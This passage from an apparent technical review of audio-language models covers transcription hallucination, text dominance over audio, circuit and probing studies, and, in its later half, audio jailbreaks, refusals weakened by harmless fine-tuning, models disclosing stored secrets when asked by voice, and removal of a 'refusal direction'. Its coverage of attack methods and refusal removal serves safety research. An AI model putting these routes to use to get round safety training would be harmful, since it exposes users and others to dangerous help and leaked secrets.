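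People with speech disorders may benefit least from these remedies. Long pauses like those in the aphasia interviews can cause a model to invent text, but a remedy that favours silence could also delete slow or faint speech. Neither the figures for rejected speech nor the voice activity detector's 0% covers such speakers, because both come from LibriSpeech, which contains only audiobooks. A direct test would be to run the remedies on the aphasia interviews and count both invented and deleted words.

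The fixes inside the model also remain specific to Whisper. Nvidia's Canary and Parakeet invent words too, but a direction or attention head found in Whisper has no counterpart at the same place in another network. Researchers would have to repeat the search for each model, which they cannot do for commercial systems whose parameters are secret.

For audio-language models, there is at least some work on detection. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* measures how much of each head's attention goes to the sound rather than to the text already written:

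$$\text{AudioRatio} = \frac{A_{\text{audio}}}{A_{\text{audio}} + A_{\text{text}}}$$

A classifier trained on these ratios reached an F1 of 0.64 for a small Voxtral model on parliamentary speeches, compared with 0.42 for a simple measure of the model's uncertainty. The labels came from an automatic rule that missed more than half of the hallucinations in a hand-checked sample. For Qwen2-Audio on telephone calls, the classifier was less accurate than the simple uncertainty measures. It flagged 67% of the transcripts, although the rule had labelled only 21% as hallucinated.

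## How audio-language models weigh sound against text

An audio-language model often receives a recording together with written text, such as a chat history, a customer record or an automatic transcript. If a caller asks for five tickets and the transcript has "three", the answer depends on which source the model follows. Text dominance is the tendency to follow the text even when the recording contradicts it.

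### How often models follow the text

Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, tested four models on 57,602 such conflicts in eight languages. Each test paired a volunteer's recording with a transcript that differed in one detail, for example a number or a missing "not", and a question with two possible answers. The prompt warned that the transcript might be wrong and told the model to answer from the audio. The text dominance rate is

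$$\text{TDR} = \frac{\text{answers that follow the text}}{\text{answers that follow the text} + \text{answers that follow the audio}}$$

| Model | Text dominance rate | Accuracy with audio alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.6% | 97.2% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 92.7% |
| Ultravox | 48.8% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 63.2% | 77.9% |

Poor speech recognition explains only part of this. Billa also replaced the recording with a Whisper transcript that had the key detail right, so the models received two conflicting texts. Gemini then followed the incorrect text in 1.6% of cases and GPT-4o in 0.9%.

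How often Gemini followed the text depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. On English and Japanese, it did so in 19.0% of cases with the standard warning and 3.8% when the prompt described the transcript as deliberately corrupted. Asking Gemini to transcribe the recording first raised the rate to 33.0%.

Billa's retraining of Ultravox suggests that the model's tendency to follow text over conflicting audio comes mainly from its language model. Ultravox originally followed the text in 49.4% of conflicts. Small changes to the language model lowered this rate to 25.5%, while retraining only the projector, which converts audio features into inputs for the language model, raised it to 75.9%. Neither change is a good fix, because both reduced accuracy when answering from sound alone from 80% to about 55%.

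In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) recreated these conflicts between audio and text to study the internals of Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox. They had synthetic voices read both versions of each sentence, so that either version could be the spoken one. Qwen2-Audio followed the text about 70% of the time when the text came last, but only 47 to 50% when the recording came last. For Qwen2-Audio, input order therefore mattered about as much as whether the source was written or spoken. Ultravox followed the text 56 to 66% of the time in every arrangement.

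The paper's example prompt instructs the model to use the inputs it receives but doesn't specify which to trust, so neither an answer that matches the recording nor one that matches the text is strictly wrong. The paper's "audio accuracy" is therefore the share of answers that match the recording.

### Finding a circuit for each source

Cho and colleagues searched each model for one circuit that answers questions from text and another that answers them from sound. To find the text circuit, they compared runs on a sentence such as "Closed stations are shown in normal font" with runs on the same sentence after replacing "Closed" with "Open". The circuit consists of the components that account for the change in the answer. They found the audio circuit the same way, using spoken versions of the sentences.

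Activation patching could test every component separately, but this would take far too long in a large model. Attribution patching estimates the effect of each patch from gradients instead. It multiplies the change in a component's activation by the rate at which the answer changes with that activation. This rate can vary between the two inputs, so the version with integrated gradients averages it over $K$ steps from the altered input to the original:

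$$S(v) = \left(a_v^{\text{orig}} - a_v^{\text{alt}}\right)^{\top} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_{a_v} F(\tilde{e}_k), \qquad \tilde{e}_k = e^{\text{alt}} + \frac{k}{K}\left(e^{\text{orig}} - e^{\text{alt}}\right)$$

Here $a_v$ is the activation of component $v$, $e$ is the input converted to vectors, and $F$ is the difference between the scores of the two answers. Cho and colleagues used five steps.

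Suppose a component's activation is a single number, 3 for the original sentence and 1 for the altered one, and the gradients at the five steps are 0.1, 0.4, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. Their average is 0.4, so the component's score is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Using only the last gradient would give 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, half as much.

Because these scores are estimates, the researchers then test the circuit as a whole. They keep its components as they are in the original run and give all other components their activations from the altered run. The faithfulness score is the share of the original behaviour that survives:

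$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{G_{\text{circuit}} - G_{\text{alt}}}{G_{\text{orig}} - G_{\text{alt}}}$$

$G$ is the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong answer. If $G$ is 4 for the original sentence, −2 for the altered one and 3 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 5/6, or 0.83.

Cho and colleagues chose the smallest circuits with a faithfulness above 0.8, which contained 20% of the components in Qwen2-Audio and 10% in Ultravox. These circuits are very large, since a fifth of Qwen2-Audio's 1,024 attention heads would be about 205, and they also include neurons. Researchers can use them to decide where to intervene, but could not read the steps of a calculation from them. Cho and colleagues found the circuits using English questions with a single source, so the circuits may not include the components that settle a conflict between sources.

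### Where sound and text meet

In Qwen2-Audio, the two circuits share almost no components at the positions that hold the sentence itself. Their overlap there, corrected for chance, is about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. In Ultravox it is above 0.40, so the idea of separate pathways fits Qwen2-Audio better. Across the two models, the overlap is 0.54 to 0.68 at the positions of the question and 0.66 to 0.89 where the answer begins.

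Cho and colleagues also swapped components between the audio and text circuits, using the audio circuit's components for a text question or the reverse. Swapping components at the positions of the question and the answer hardly affected performance, but swapping them at the positions of the sentence reduced it to near chance in both models.

The vectors for the spoken and written sentences also become more similar in the late layers. This is weaker evidence of a shared meaning, because unrelated vectors can become more similar with depth. Comparing recordings with unrelated sentences would show how much of the increase in similarity is specific to matching content.

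The depth at which sound and text meet differs between models. Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, replaced a recording with silence, then restored the vectors at the text positions in one layer from the normal run. They measured how much of the right answer's probability $P$ returned:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{silence}}}{P_{\text{normal}} - P_{\text{silence}}}$$

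In two Qwen models, recovery stayed near zero through the early layers and rose sharply somewhere between layers 18 and 31. It rose gradually in DeSTA, a model family that also uses Whisper's encoder, and much earlier in Voxtral. Recovery must reach 1 at the last layer, where the restored vectors already contain the answer, so only the start of the rise is informative. Silence may also be a poor neutral input, since models with a Whisper encoder can hallucinate speech in silent audio.

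The last token of the prompt had the largest effect in every model. In *AudioLens*, Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025) found something similar. When they blocked that token from attending to the audio, accuracy usually dropped, even though earlier text tokens could still pass on information from the audio. The models seem to take much of the information they need from the audio only as they begin to answer.

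### Does the text suppress the sound?

To test how the circuits affect answers when the recording and the text conflict, Cho and colleagues replaced one circuit's activations with their averages. The table gives the share of answers that followed the recording.

| Changed detail | Qwen2-Audio, intact | Without text circuit | Without audio circuit | Ultravox, intact | Without text circuit | Without audio circuit |
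|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 33% | 82% | 13% | 37% | 92% | 4% |
| Negation | 40% | 67% | 45% | 22% | 81% | 6% |
| Number | 44% | 85% | 13% | 18% | 95% | 0% |
| Time | 37% | 79% | 16% | 36% | 93% | 1% |

The models retain the information in the recording even when it conflicts with the text, since they can use it once the text circuit is removed. Cho and colleagues go further and conclude that the text circuit suppresses the sound.

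Simple competition between sound and text would produce the same numbers. Removing the text circuit removes the evidence for the written answer, and because there are only two options, the spoken answer gains whatever the written one loses. Removing the audio circuit had the opposite effect in seven of the eight cases, but that is weak evidence that sound suppresses text. The 82% is also close to the 78% that Qwen2-Audio scored in Billa's tests without a transcript. To establish suppression, researchers would have to show that the audio circuit contributes less to the spoken answer when contradictory text is present.

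With both circuits removed, Qwen2-Audio followed the recording 45 to 55% of the time, while Ultravox did so only 35 to 44% of the time. So part of Ultravox's preference for text must come from components outside the two circuits.

### Back-patching

Removing a circuit would damage the model's other abilities, so Cho and colleagues tried a gentler change that requires no training. Back-patching runs the model once and saves the vectors at the audio positions in a late layer. It then runs the model again and puts those vectors into an earlier layer:

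$$h_{\text{audio}}^{(\text{early})} \leftarrow h_{\text{audio}}^{(\text{late})}$$

The late vectors are larger and more like text vectors, which may give the sound more influence relative to the text in the layers that follow. The share of answers that followed the recording rose from 35% to 46%, averaged over both models and eight languages. The gain was 16 percentage points for Qwen2-Audio and 7 for Ultravox.

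Cho and colleagues treat 50% as the score of a balanced model, but guessing would also produce a score of 50%. Guessing is an unlikely explanation, however, because Qwen2-Audio's accuracy stayed at about 92% when speech and text agreed, and the larger Qwen3-Omni reached 58 to 70% after back-patching on English examples where speech and text conflicted.

The gains depend heavily on the choice of layers. The researchers chose the best layers for each language and type of conflict on 50 examples, then measured the effect on 100 others. With one fixed pair of layers for Qwen2-Audio, the average gain shrank to 6 points, and the model followed the recording less often in English and Japanese. With human voices instead of synthetic ones, the gain was 13 points for Qwen2-Audio and only 2 for Ultravox.

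Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, could not reproduce the effect of back-patching in Qwen2-Audio when they used the published layers for English with a different synthetic voice. Back-patching changed 26 of 300 answers, 14 towards the recording and 12 away from it, a net change of 2. The original English gain of ten points would have meant a net change of 30. They attribute their result to the method's sensitivity to its settings and do not consider it a refutation, but back-patching is of little practical use if it fails with a new voice.

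Attention knockout, which blocks chosen positions from attending to others, was more successful. It was tested on conflicts between audio and text about the voice itself, such as a text that describes a female speaker as male. In multiple-choice questions, Qwen2-Audio followed the text 98% of the time, even when the answer position was blocked from attending to the false claim in all 32 layers, apparently because the claim had already been copied to the tokens in between. When the model wrote freely, it followed the text 100% of the time without blocking, but only 38% of the time when each new token was blocked from attending to the claim in layers 10 to 21.

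Most studies of text dominance use multiple-choice questions because they are easy to score, but the results may not predict whether a repair will work in conversation. Most of the evidence about the models' internals comes from Qwen2-Audio, a 2024 model.

### Strengthening the response to sound

Another approach is to amplify the effect of the recording. Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026), in *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*, measured how much of each attention head's attention went to the audio just before the answer. They chose the 20 heads where this share correlated most strongly, positively or negatively, with whether the answer was right. For each new question, they ran the model with the recording and with silence, and added a multiple of the difference to the final vector:

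$$h^* = h^{\text{audio}} + \beta \sum_l w_l \left(h_l^{\text{audio}} - h_l^{\text{silence}}\right)$$

The weight $w_l$ is the share of the chosen heads that lie in layer $l$, and $\beta$ sets the strength.

On MMAU, a multiple-choice test about speech, music and other sounds, accuracy rose from 49.2% to 57.3% for Qwen2-Audio and from 64.5% to 69.4% for R1-AQA, a related model. With layers chosen from random heads, the gains were about 2 points. MMAU does not pair its recordings with false transcripts, so the results show that the models used sound better in general, but not that they chose better between conflicting sources.

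Attention to the audio is also an imperfect sign that a head uses it. *Inherited Heads* (2026) ranked attention heads once by how much they attend to a passage and again by how much their attention moves when the question changes. The two top-100 lists shared 69 heads in Qwen2-Audio, 37 in SALMONN and 4 in Ultravox. Shifting the attention of a hundred heads made the models describe a chosen speaker in over 90% of trials, even though those heads were chosen using a text-only model.

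Giving sound more weight can also reduce accuracy. In *When Text Misleads* (2026), adding speech to the transcript helped several models when the two conflicted, but made them less accurate when the transcript already supported the right answer.

### Tone of voice: lost, misread or unused

Rising pitch can turn "He is on the lilo" into a question. If a model classifies that question as a statement, the pitch information may have been lost before it reached the language model, or the language model may have misinterpreted it or represented it correctly without using it in the answer. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged use a sequence of tests to distinguish these failures.

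| Failure | Tone readable in the projector's output? | Right category readable in the language model? | Tone fully reflected in the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not heard | No | No | No |
| Misread | Yes | No | No |
| Heard but unused | Yes | Yes | No |

Linear probes provide the first test, and the logit lens the second. It compares the scores of words such as "question" and "statement" at each layer, and the researchers report the AUROC at the best layer. For the last test, the model answers from the transcript alone, from the recording, and from the transcript with a written note about the tone. The measure is how much of the note's benefit the recording provides:

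$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{recording} - \text{transcript}}{\text{transcript with note} - \text{transcript}}$$

Suppose a model recognises 20% of questions from the transcript, 80% with the note and 40% from the recording. The recording then recovers 20 of the 60 percentage points gained with the note, or 33%.

The transcript test should use the same model as the other tests, because models with similar accuracy can make different errors. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) gave identical transcripts to GPT-5.2 and gpt-audio-1.5, which were about equally accurate. On one dataset, however, only gpt-audio-1.5's errors depended on how much the words and the voice differed in emotion.

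Peng and Nuchged tested Qwen2.5-Omni, Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal, Nvidia's Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio on distinguishing questions from statements and on recognising four emotions in two collections of acted speech. They excluded DeSTA2.5 from one collection because the model had been trained on it, leaving 11 pairs of model and task.

Eight pairs had a clear internal signal, with an AUROC of 0.81 or more, and seven of these underused it. The exception was Audio Flamingo 3, which recovered 92% of the note's benefit on one emotion collection. In the three pairs without a clear signal, Phi-4 had mostly lost the information about emotion before it reached the language model, and Qwen2.5-Omni partly misread the emotion. DeSTA2.5 underused its signal the most. Its internal scores separated questions from statements perfectly, but it answered "statement" for every recording.

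Three of the seven verdicts are weaker than the count suggests. For questions and statements, a second measure found only 0.23 to 0.41 bits of usable information, out of a possible 1, in the three models other than Audio Flamingo 3. For Audio Flamingo 3, the margin of error included zero.

To test whether the internal signal can affect the answer, Peng and Nuchged added the average difference between two categories to the vector at the answer position. This shifted the scores in the expected direction in all 18 combinations they tried. Qwen2.5-Omni went from labelling 37% of angry recordings as angry to labelling 100% of them correctly, but strong edits also made it label some neutral recordings as angry. They conclude that the edit biases the model towards one answer rather than selectively restoring the correct one.

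A badly placed cut-off could explain both the underuse and the effect of the edits. Even with a perfect AUROC, a model can answer "statement" every time if all its scores fall on that side of the cut-off. The edit would then work by pushing all the scores towards the other side. In DeSTA2.5, the emotion signal was strongest in layer 32 of 32, so in that model, at least, the information had almost reached the output. Setting a new cut-off on separate recordings would show how much of the underuse is a bias towards certain answers.

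*AudioLens* had earlier suggested that models lose information between their middle and last layers. When a model named the wrong emotion, language or animal, the right label often ranked first in a middle layer and then fell behind. This pattern partly reflects how Yang and colleagues sorted the recordings, because whenever the answer is wrong, the right label must have fallen behind by the last layer. Adding the middle layer's vector back in five layers later improved DeSTA2's accuracy at recognizing animals by 16.3% in relative terms, or roughly three percentage points from a baseline of about 19%.

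### Sounds forgotten during a conversation

A model may also identify a sound when it occurs but fail to name it several turns later. In *Why Can't They Remember?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) mixed one background sound, such as rain or a car horn, into the first thing a user said. After more conversation, they asked the model a multiple-choice question about either the sound or a fact the user had mentioned.

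Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on questions about the sound fell from 70% when the question followed immediately to 56% in a 16-turn conversation, while its accuracy on the spoken fact fell from 92% to 84%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model lost about 31% of its advantage over guessing for sounds and 12% for facts. Qwen2-Audio was only 39% accurate on sounds even when the question followed immediately, mainly because it failed to recognise them.

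Qwen2.5-Omni retained information about the sound in the long conversations. A probe on layer 25 identified the sound 70% of the time, and 48% of the time when the model's own answer was wrong, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten sounds. Increasing attention to the first turn did not help noticeably more than increasing attention to a random stretch.

Xiao and colleagues then replaced the vector at the answer position in layer 25 with one from another conversation. When the other conversation had the same sound and a correct answer, accuracy on the failed questions rose from 13% to 75%. A vector from a conversation with a different sound gave 17%, and one from another failed conversation with the same sound gave 22%. The researchers conclude that the model still has the information but in a form that its last layers cannot use.

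The replacement vector may have carried the other conversation's answer. Layer 25 is close to the end of this 28-layer model, so a vector taken there from a correct answer about rain may already favour "rain". The two control results also fit this explanation, since those vectors would carry wrong answers. Counting how often a vector from a conversation with a car horn makes the model answer "car horn" would help to test this explanation. The conversations were also simpler than real ones, with one synthetic voice and a single background sound at a fixed loudness.

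## Why safety training holds less well for spoken requests

An audio-language model can register a sound without acting on it, which matters most when the model should refuse a request. Developers train these models to refuse requests for help with crimes, weapons or self-harm. An audio jailbreak is a sound input that makes a safety-trained model answer a request it should refuse.

Most safety training uses text. The language model usually learns to refuse requests before developers connect it to a speech encoder, and the audio training that follows mainly teaches it to transcribe speech and answer questions. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) argue in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* that the model therefore inherits its refusals of spoken requests from text, and that little reinforces them.

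People can also say the same sentence in many ways. Ten accents, five emotions, three ages and four speeds already give 600 versions. The encoder passes on much of this variation, along with room noise, so the language model receives vectors that its text-based safety training never covered. Luo and colleagues judge that research on attacks is well ahead of research on defences.

### Kinds of audio jailbreak

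*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sorts published attacks by what they change. Some change the meaning of the request, for example by making it part of a story. Others keep the request but change the speaking style, such as the accent, emotion or apparent age. Signal attacks alter the recording, with ordinary effects such as echo or with small distortions computed to mislead a particular model. The last group changes the model's internal representation of the sound, which requires some access to the model.

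The researchers tested most of these on ten open models, using 100 harmful requests read by a synthetic voice.

| What the attack changes | Share of requests that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain spoken request) | 7.1% |
| Meaning: an openly stated jailbreak | 17.6% |
| Meaning: a story or role-play | 37.6% |
| Meaning: harmless material around the request | 16.5% |
| Speaking style, any of several versions | 45.8% |
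| Signal, any of several versions | 22.3% |
| Internal representation | Not tested |

The same models refused 17.1% of 100 harmless requests, so they were not simply too permissive. The attacks on meaning work much as they do in text. Only the speaking-style and signal attacks are specific to sound, and these attacks were counted as successful if any version worked.

### The same request, typed and spoken

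For plain harmful requests, the gap between text and speech can be very small. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models the same requests as text and as synthetic speech, and measured how often the models refused or redirected the user to safe help. The table shows the English results for the standard version of each model. The jailbreaks are single-message attacks.

| Model | Plain, typed | Plain, spoken | Jailbreak, typed | Jailbreak, spoken |
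|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4% | 98.5% | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| MiMo-Audio | 93.3% | 94.3% | 22.5% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0% | 98.2% | 43.6% | 44.2% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | No text input | 97.0% | No text input | 20.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 92.2% | 17.4% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5% | 92.1% | 24.3% | 29.4% |

Of the models that accept both text and speech, only Kimi-Audio refused spoken requests less often than written ones. The others refused spoken requests at least as often, and sometimes refused spoken jailbreaks far more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that models tend to give longer, more detailed answers to text and short refusals to speech. The direction of the gap also varied in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026), where Microsoft's Phi-4 gave slightly more toxic answers to audio and Qwen2-Audio gave slightly more toxic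 answers to text.

*RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) used real voices to test eight models in five languages on requests for harmful help and on stereotypes about social groups. Spoken input gave the highest share of unsafe or controversial answers, between 10% and 44% depending on the model. However, in the spoken tests a person spoke a harmful statement and then typed a short question about it, while the text version contained everything in one message. Splitting the request between speech and text may therefore account for some of the difference.

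In a second comparison from the same study, Savoldi and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a few seconds of silence or background noise to identical typed requests. This raised Voxtral's share of unsafe or controversial answers by up to 20 percentage points, and most of the other open models also got worse. The added audio contained no request, so the words cannot explain the change. Audio input may put the language model into a state shaped by its later audio training, which included few examples of refusing.

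Language mattered too. Across all models and input types, 5.1% of answers were unsafe in English and 10.0% in the other four languages.

A model can also look safe because it misunderstood the request. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 gave the fewest unsafe answers in *RedVox*, about 1%, but another 9.9% of its answers were harmless only because they addressed something the user had not asked about. Better speech recognition could turn some of these into harmful answers.

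Among the tests in *VoxSafeBench* that used the same wording in text and speech, the largest gap was in protecting secrets such as card numbers and passwords. The models were supposed to withhold these when asked to repeat, format or save them. Gemini 3 Pro disclosed them in 23.9% of typed cases and 77.7% of spoken ones. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 68.5% and 89.8%. The open models disclosed slightly less in speech, but they already disclosed secrets in at least 67% of typed cases.

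### When only the voice signals the risk

Some requests look harmless in writing but are risky because of who is asking. An adult who asks how to use a power drill should get instructions, but a young child should be told to find an adult. Wang and colleagues tested such cases after reminding each model that the speaker's voice and the background might matter.

GPT-4o-Audio answered every request in a child's voice as if an adult had asked. Qwen3-Omni could tell a child's voice from an adult's 90.0% of the time when asked directly, but it mentioned the child and adjusted its answer in only 0.5% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro did both in 39.5% of cases, and in 85.0% when a written note stated that the speaker was a child. Gemini 3 Pro could usually detect a child's voice and mostly gave the right response when told the speaker was a child, but it often failed to adjust its answer when the voice was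 the only cue. The same failure occurs when models correctly detect a spoken question but still label it as a statement.

Anger was different because a written note that the speaker was angry raised Gemini 3 Pro's rate of cautious answers only from 16.3% to 32.0%. The model often failed to answer cautiously even when the anger was stated in text.

### One attempt or a hundred

An attacker who gets a refusal can try again with another recording. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one harmful answer is $1-0.98^{10}$, or 18%, after ten attempts and $1-0.98^{100}$, or 87%, after a hundred. Testing each request once would give a success rate of 2% for the same model, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

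Real attempts are not independent, because two recordings of the same sentence go through the same network and will probably get similar answers if their vectors are similar. Requests also differ in difficulty. Suppose the 2% success rate is an average over requests, half of which have a 4% chance per attempt and half no chance at all. After a hundred attempts at each request, about 49% of the requests would have produced a harmful answer, not 87%. If instead 2% of the requests always worked and the rest never did, the figure would stay at 2% however often the attacker tried. An attacker who learns from each refusal can raise the success rate by improving later attempts.

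The 45.8% that Feng and colleagues report for speaking style is the share of requests for which at least one version succeeded. The 7.1% for plain speech is not calculated this way, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Eight independent attempts with a 7.1% chance each would succeed at least once about 45% of the time, even if accent and emotion made no difference. A fair test of speaking style would play the plain recording as many times as there are styled versions, with the same randomness in the model's answers, and compare the two totals.

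### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

Companies often adapt an open model by training it further on their own recordings. In April 2026, Roh and colleagues reported that this training can weaken a model's refusals even when every recording is harmless. They trained Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni on four datasets, then gave the models harmful requests in a synthetic voice.

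The table shows the share of 520 harmful requests that got a harmful answer after training on SD-QA, a set of ordinary spoken questions. The researchers trained on either random parts of the dataset or the parts that most resembled harmful requests in meaning or sound.

| Model | Before training | After training on random parts | Highest result with the most similar parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6% | 2.9–32.7% | 87.1% |
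| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 13.9–24.6% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 5.2–12.3% | 37.7% |

The results for randomly chosen recordings matter most for ordinary users, who would have no reason to pick recordings that resemble harmful requests. Refusals weakened in eight of these nine runs, usually by 5 to 17 percentage points.

The 87.1% is an extreme case. On a second set of harmful requests, the rate for the same version of Kimi-Audio rose only from 14.2% to 26.3%. The rate also varied erratically with the amount of training data, falling slightly below the starting level with a random half of the data but reaching 32.7% with three quarters. Repeating each run with other random seeds would show how much of the 87.1% comes from the choice of recordings.

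The most damaging kind of similarity varied between models. For Kimi-Audio it was similarity in meaning, while for Qwen2.5-Omni similarity in sound did more damage than similarity in meaning. Roh and colleagues attribute this difference to how each model converts the encoder's vectors before they reach the language model.

The proposed mechanism is that the models still recognise harmful requests but stop refusing them. Training on harmless audio left the encoder unchanged, so the damage must have arisen later in the model. The refusal signal in the language model's late layers, measured by how far each request's vector pointed towards refusal, shrank after this training. In Audio Flamingo 3, training on transcripts of the same recordings preserved the signal and lowered the rate of harmful answers to 2.1%, compared with 20.2% after training on the audio. But harmless audio is not always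 more damaging than harmless text. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the rate was 16.4% after training on text and 9.4% after training on audio.

The evidence for the mechanism is much stronger for Audio Flamingo 3 than for Qwen2.5-Omni. The refusal direction is the difference between the original model's mean activations on requests it refused and on those it answered. Audio Flamingo 3 answered 40 of the 520 requests, but Qwen2.5-Omni answered only one, so its refusal direction may mostly reflect what was unusual about that request.

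When the researchers gave the language model a written instruction to refuse harmful requests, harmful answers on the main test fell close to zero in the versions they tried. This is better evidence that the model still recognises harm than the unchanged encoder, which does not prove it. A probe for harmful content in the retrained language model would test the claim more directly.

### Synthetic voices, automatic judges and small models

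Most of these results come from synthetic speech. Roh and colleagues used a single speech generator for all their harmful requests, so a training recording might count as similar in sound to those requests partly because it was also synthetic. Wang and colleagues repeated some of their tests with recordings of three adults reading the same scripts. The average scores changed by at most 3.2 percentage points, but the check did not cover plain harmful requests or children's voices.

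Earlier work with synthetic accents reported strong effects on safety, but *RedVox*, which used real voices, found that five of the eight models treated non-native English speakers about the same as native speakers. The difference was largest for GPT-Realtime-2, mainly because it misunderstood non-native speakers more often. The comparison included only five native speakers, so it could easily miss smaller effects.

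Another language model usually judges whether an answer is harmful. Savoldi and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-5.5, with human labels on 250 answers. Its F1 score was 0.89 for separating safe answers from all others, and 0.79 when it also had to separate unsafe answers from controversial ones. The human annotators also agreed less often when they had to make that second distinction.

Judging errors matter little when comparing models with very different rates of harmful answers, but they matter more when each request is tried many times. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, and its mistakes are independent, a model that never gives a harmful answer would still appear to fail on 63% of requests after a hundred attempts at each. Researchers should therefore check the answers flagged as harmful in any test that counts a request as failed after a single harmful answer.

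The three models in the retraining study are also a narrow sample, since all have language models of about 7 billion parameters and encoders from the Whisper family. Voxtral, with 24 billion parameters, gave the most unsafe answers in *RedVox*, so larger models are not automatically safer. The commercial models in *RedVox* did better, but their developers may also filter inputs and outputs, so an outside test cannot show how much of the difference comes from training.

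### What developers report

Developers publish little about how their models handle harmful speech. Savoldi and colleagues examined the documentation for 38 models that accept speech and follow instructions. Only 11 models had documentation that described safety tests and the languages covered, and only three of those covered languages other than English. Microsoft's Phi-4 had the widest coverage, with spoken tests in eight languages, yet up to 44% of its answers in *RedVox* were unsafe or controversial.

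OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports tests of GPT-Live-1 and a smaller version. The tests used synthetic speech designed to probe difficult cases and real recordings from users who had agreed to share their audio. Both sets concentrate on weaknesses of OpenAI's earlier voice models, so the scores do not estimate how often failures occur in ordinary use.

The new models did as well as or better than their predecessors in nearly every category. On real recordings, GPT-Live-1's score for handling emotional reliance on the model fell from 0.88 to 0.82, and the smaller model's score for sexual content fell from 0.97 to 0.95. Neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison is with older voice models, so it does not show whether the new models would respond more safely to the same requests in writing.

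OpenAI also had internal and external testers attack the models in several languages, with the surrounding safeguards switched off. In normal use, automatic checks run during the conversation and can interrupt an answer, play a spoken warning or end the call. Tests of open models don't include these checks, which may stop harmful answers that the model would otherwise give.

Google publishes less about its voice models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), a model card from March, lists automated tests, human evaluations and a review before release, but doesn't report how often the model refuses harmful spoken requests. For the most severe risks, it relies on tests of the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those tests are reasonable evidence about whether Flash Live has dangerous knowledge, since a less capable model should have less of it, but they are weaker evidence about refusals,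 which can differ between text and speech in the same model. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) again referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the safety policies of its Gemini 3.5 translation and transcription models. According to the survey in *RedVox*, the attack tests documented for Gemini 3 used text and images, not speech.

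## Where refusal sits in an audio-language model and which text-based defences work

Roh and colleagues argue that audio-language models inherit their refusals from text. If so, refusals of spoken requests should depend mainly on the language model rather than on the parts that process sound. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, tested this on five models. They removed one direction at a time from a model's internal vectors and measured how much its tendency to refuse fell.

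### Removing one direction

The test used 588 harmful requests from standard text collections, each paired with a harmless request on the same subject. A request to write malware, for example, went with a question about how security teams contain it. A synthetic voice read them all. At each layer, the researchers took the vectors at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer begins, and computed the difference between the two averages:

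$$r = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\|\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}\|}$$

They then removed this direction from the vector at every position, as Liu and colleagues did with speaker directions, and rescaled each vector to its original length.

To measure the effect, they looked only at the first token of the answer. Refusals nearly always open with a word such as "I'm" or "Sorry", and helpful answers with one such as "Sure" or "Here". If $R$ and $C$ are the two lists of openings and $z_t$ is the model's score for token $t$, the refusal margin is

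$$G = \log\sum_{t \in R} e^{z_t} - \log\sum_{t \in C} e^{z_t}$$

The margin is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a refusing opening to that of a helpful one. At zero the two are equally likely, and each additional point multiplies the ratio by about 2.7. Qwen2.5-Omni's margin on harmful requests averaged 6.85, so a refusing opening was typically about 940 times as likely as a helpful one.

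Foo and Lee computed the directions from ten categories of harm and tested them on 238 pairs from four others.

| Where they removed the direction in Qwen2.5-Omni | Change in refusal margin |
|---|---|
| Projector, one direction | −0.013 |
| Projector, 16 directions | −0.14 |
| Language model, layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

Removing the direction at layer 16 made the two kinds of opening about equally likely. Removing random directions changed the margin by at most 0.02. In Voxtral Mini, Ultravox and DeSTA2.5, removing a direction inside the language model changed the margin by 5.56 to 7.69, while removing one where the sound enters the language model changed it by at most 0.40.

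Refusal can still depend on the sound despite the projector result. When the researchers set the encoder's whole output to zero, the margin fell by 4.7 on a sample of 16 clips. They averaged all the frames of each clip to find a direction at the projector, and one dangerous word in a long sentence may barely shift such an average. Signs of harm could also be spread over more directions than the 16 they removed.

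### The same direction in text and speech

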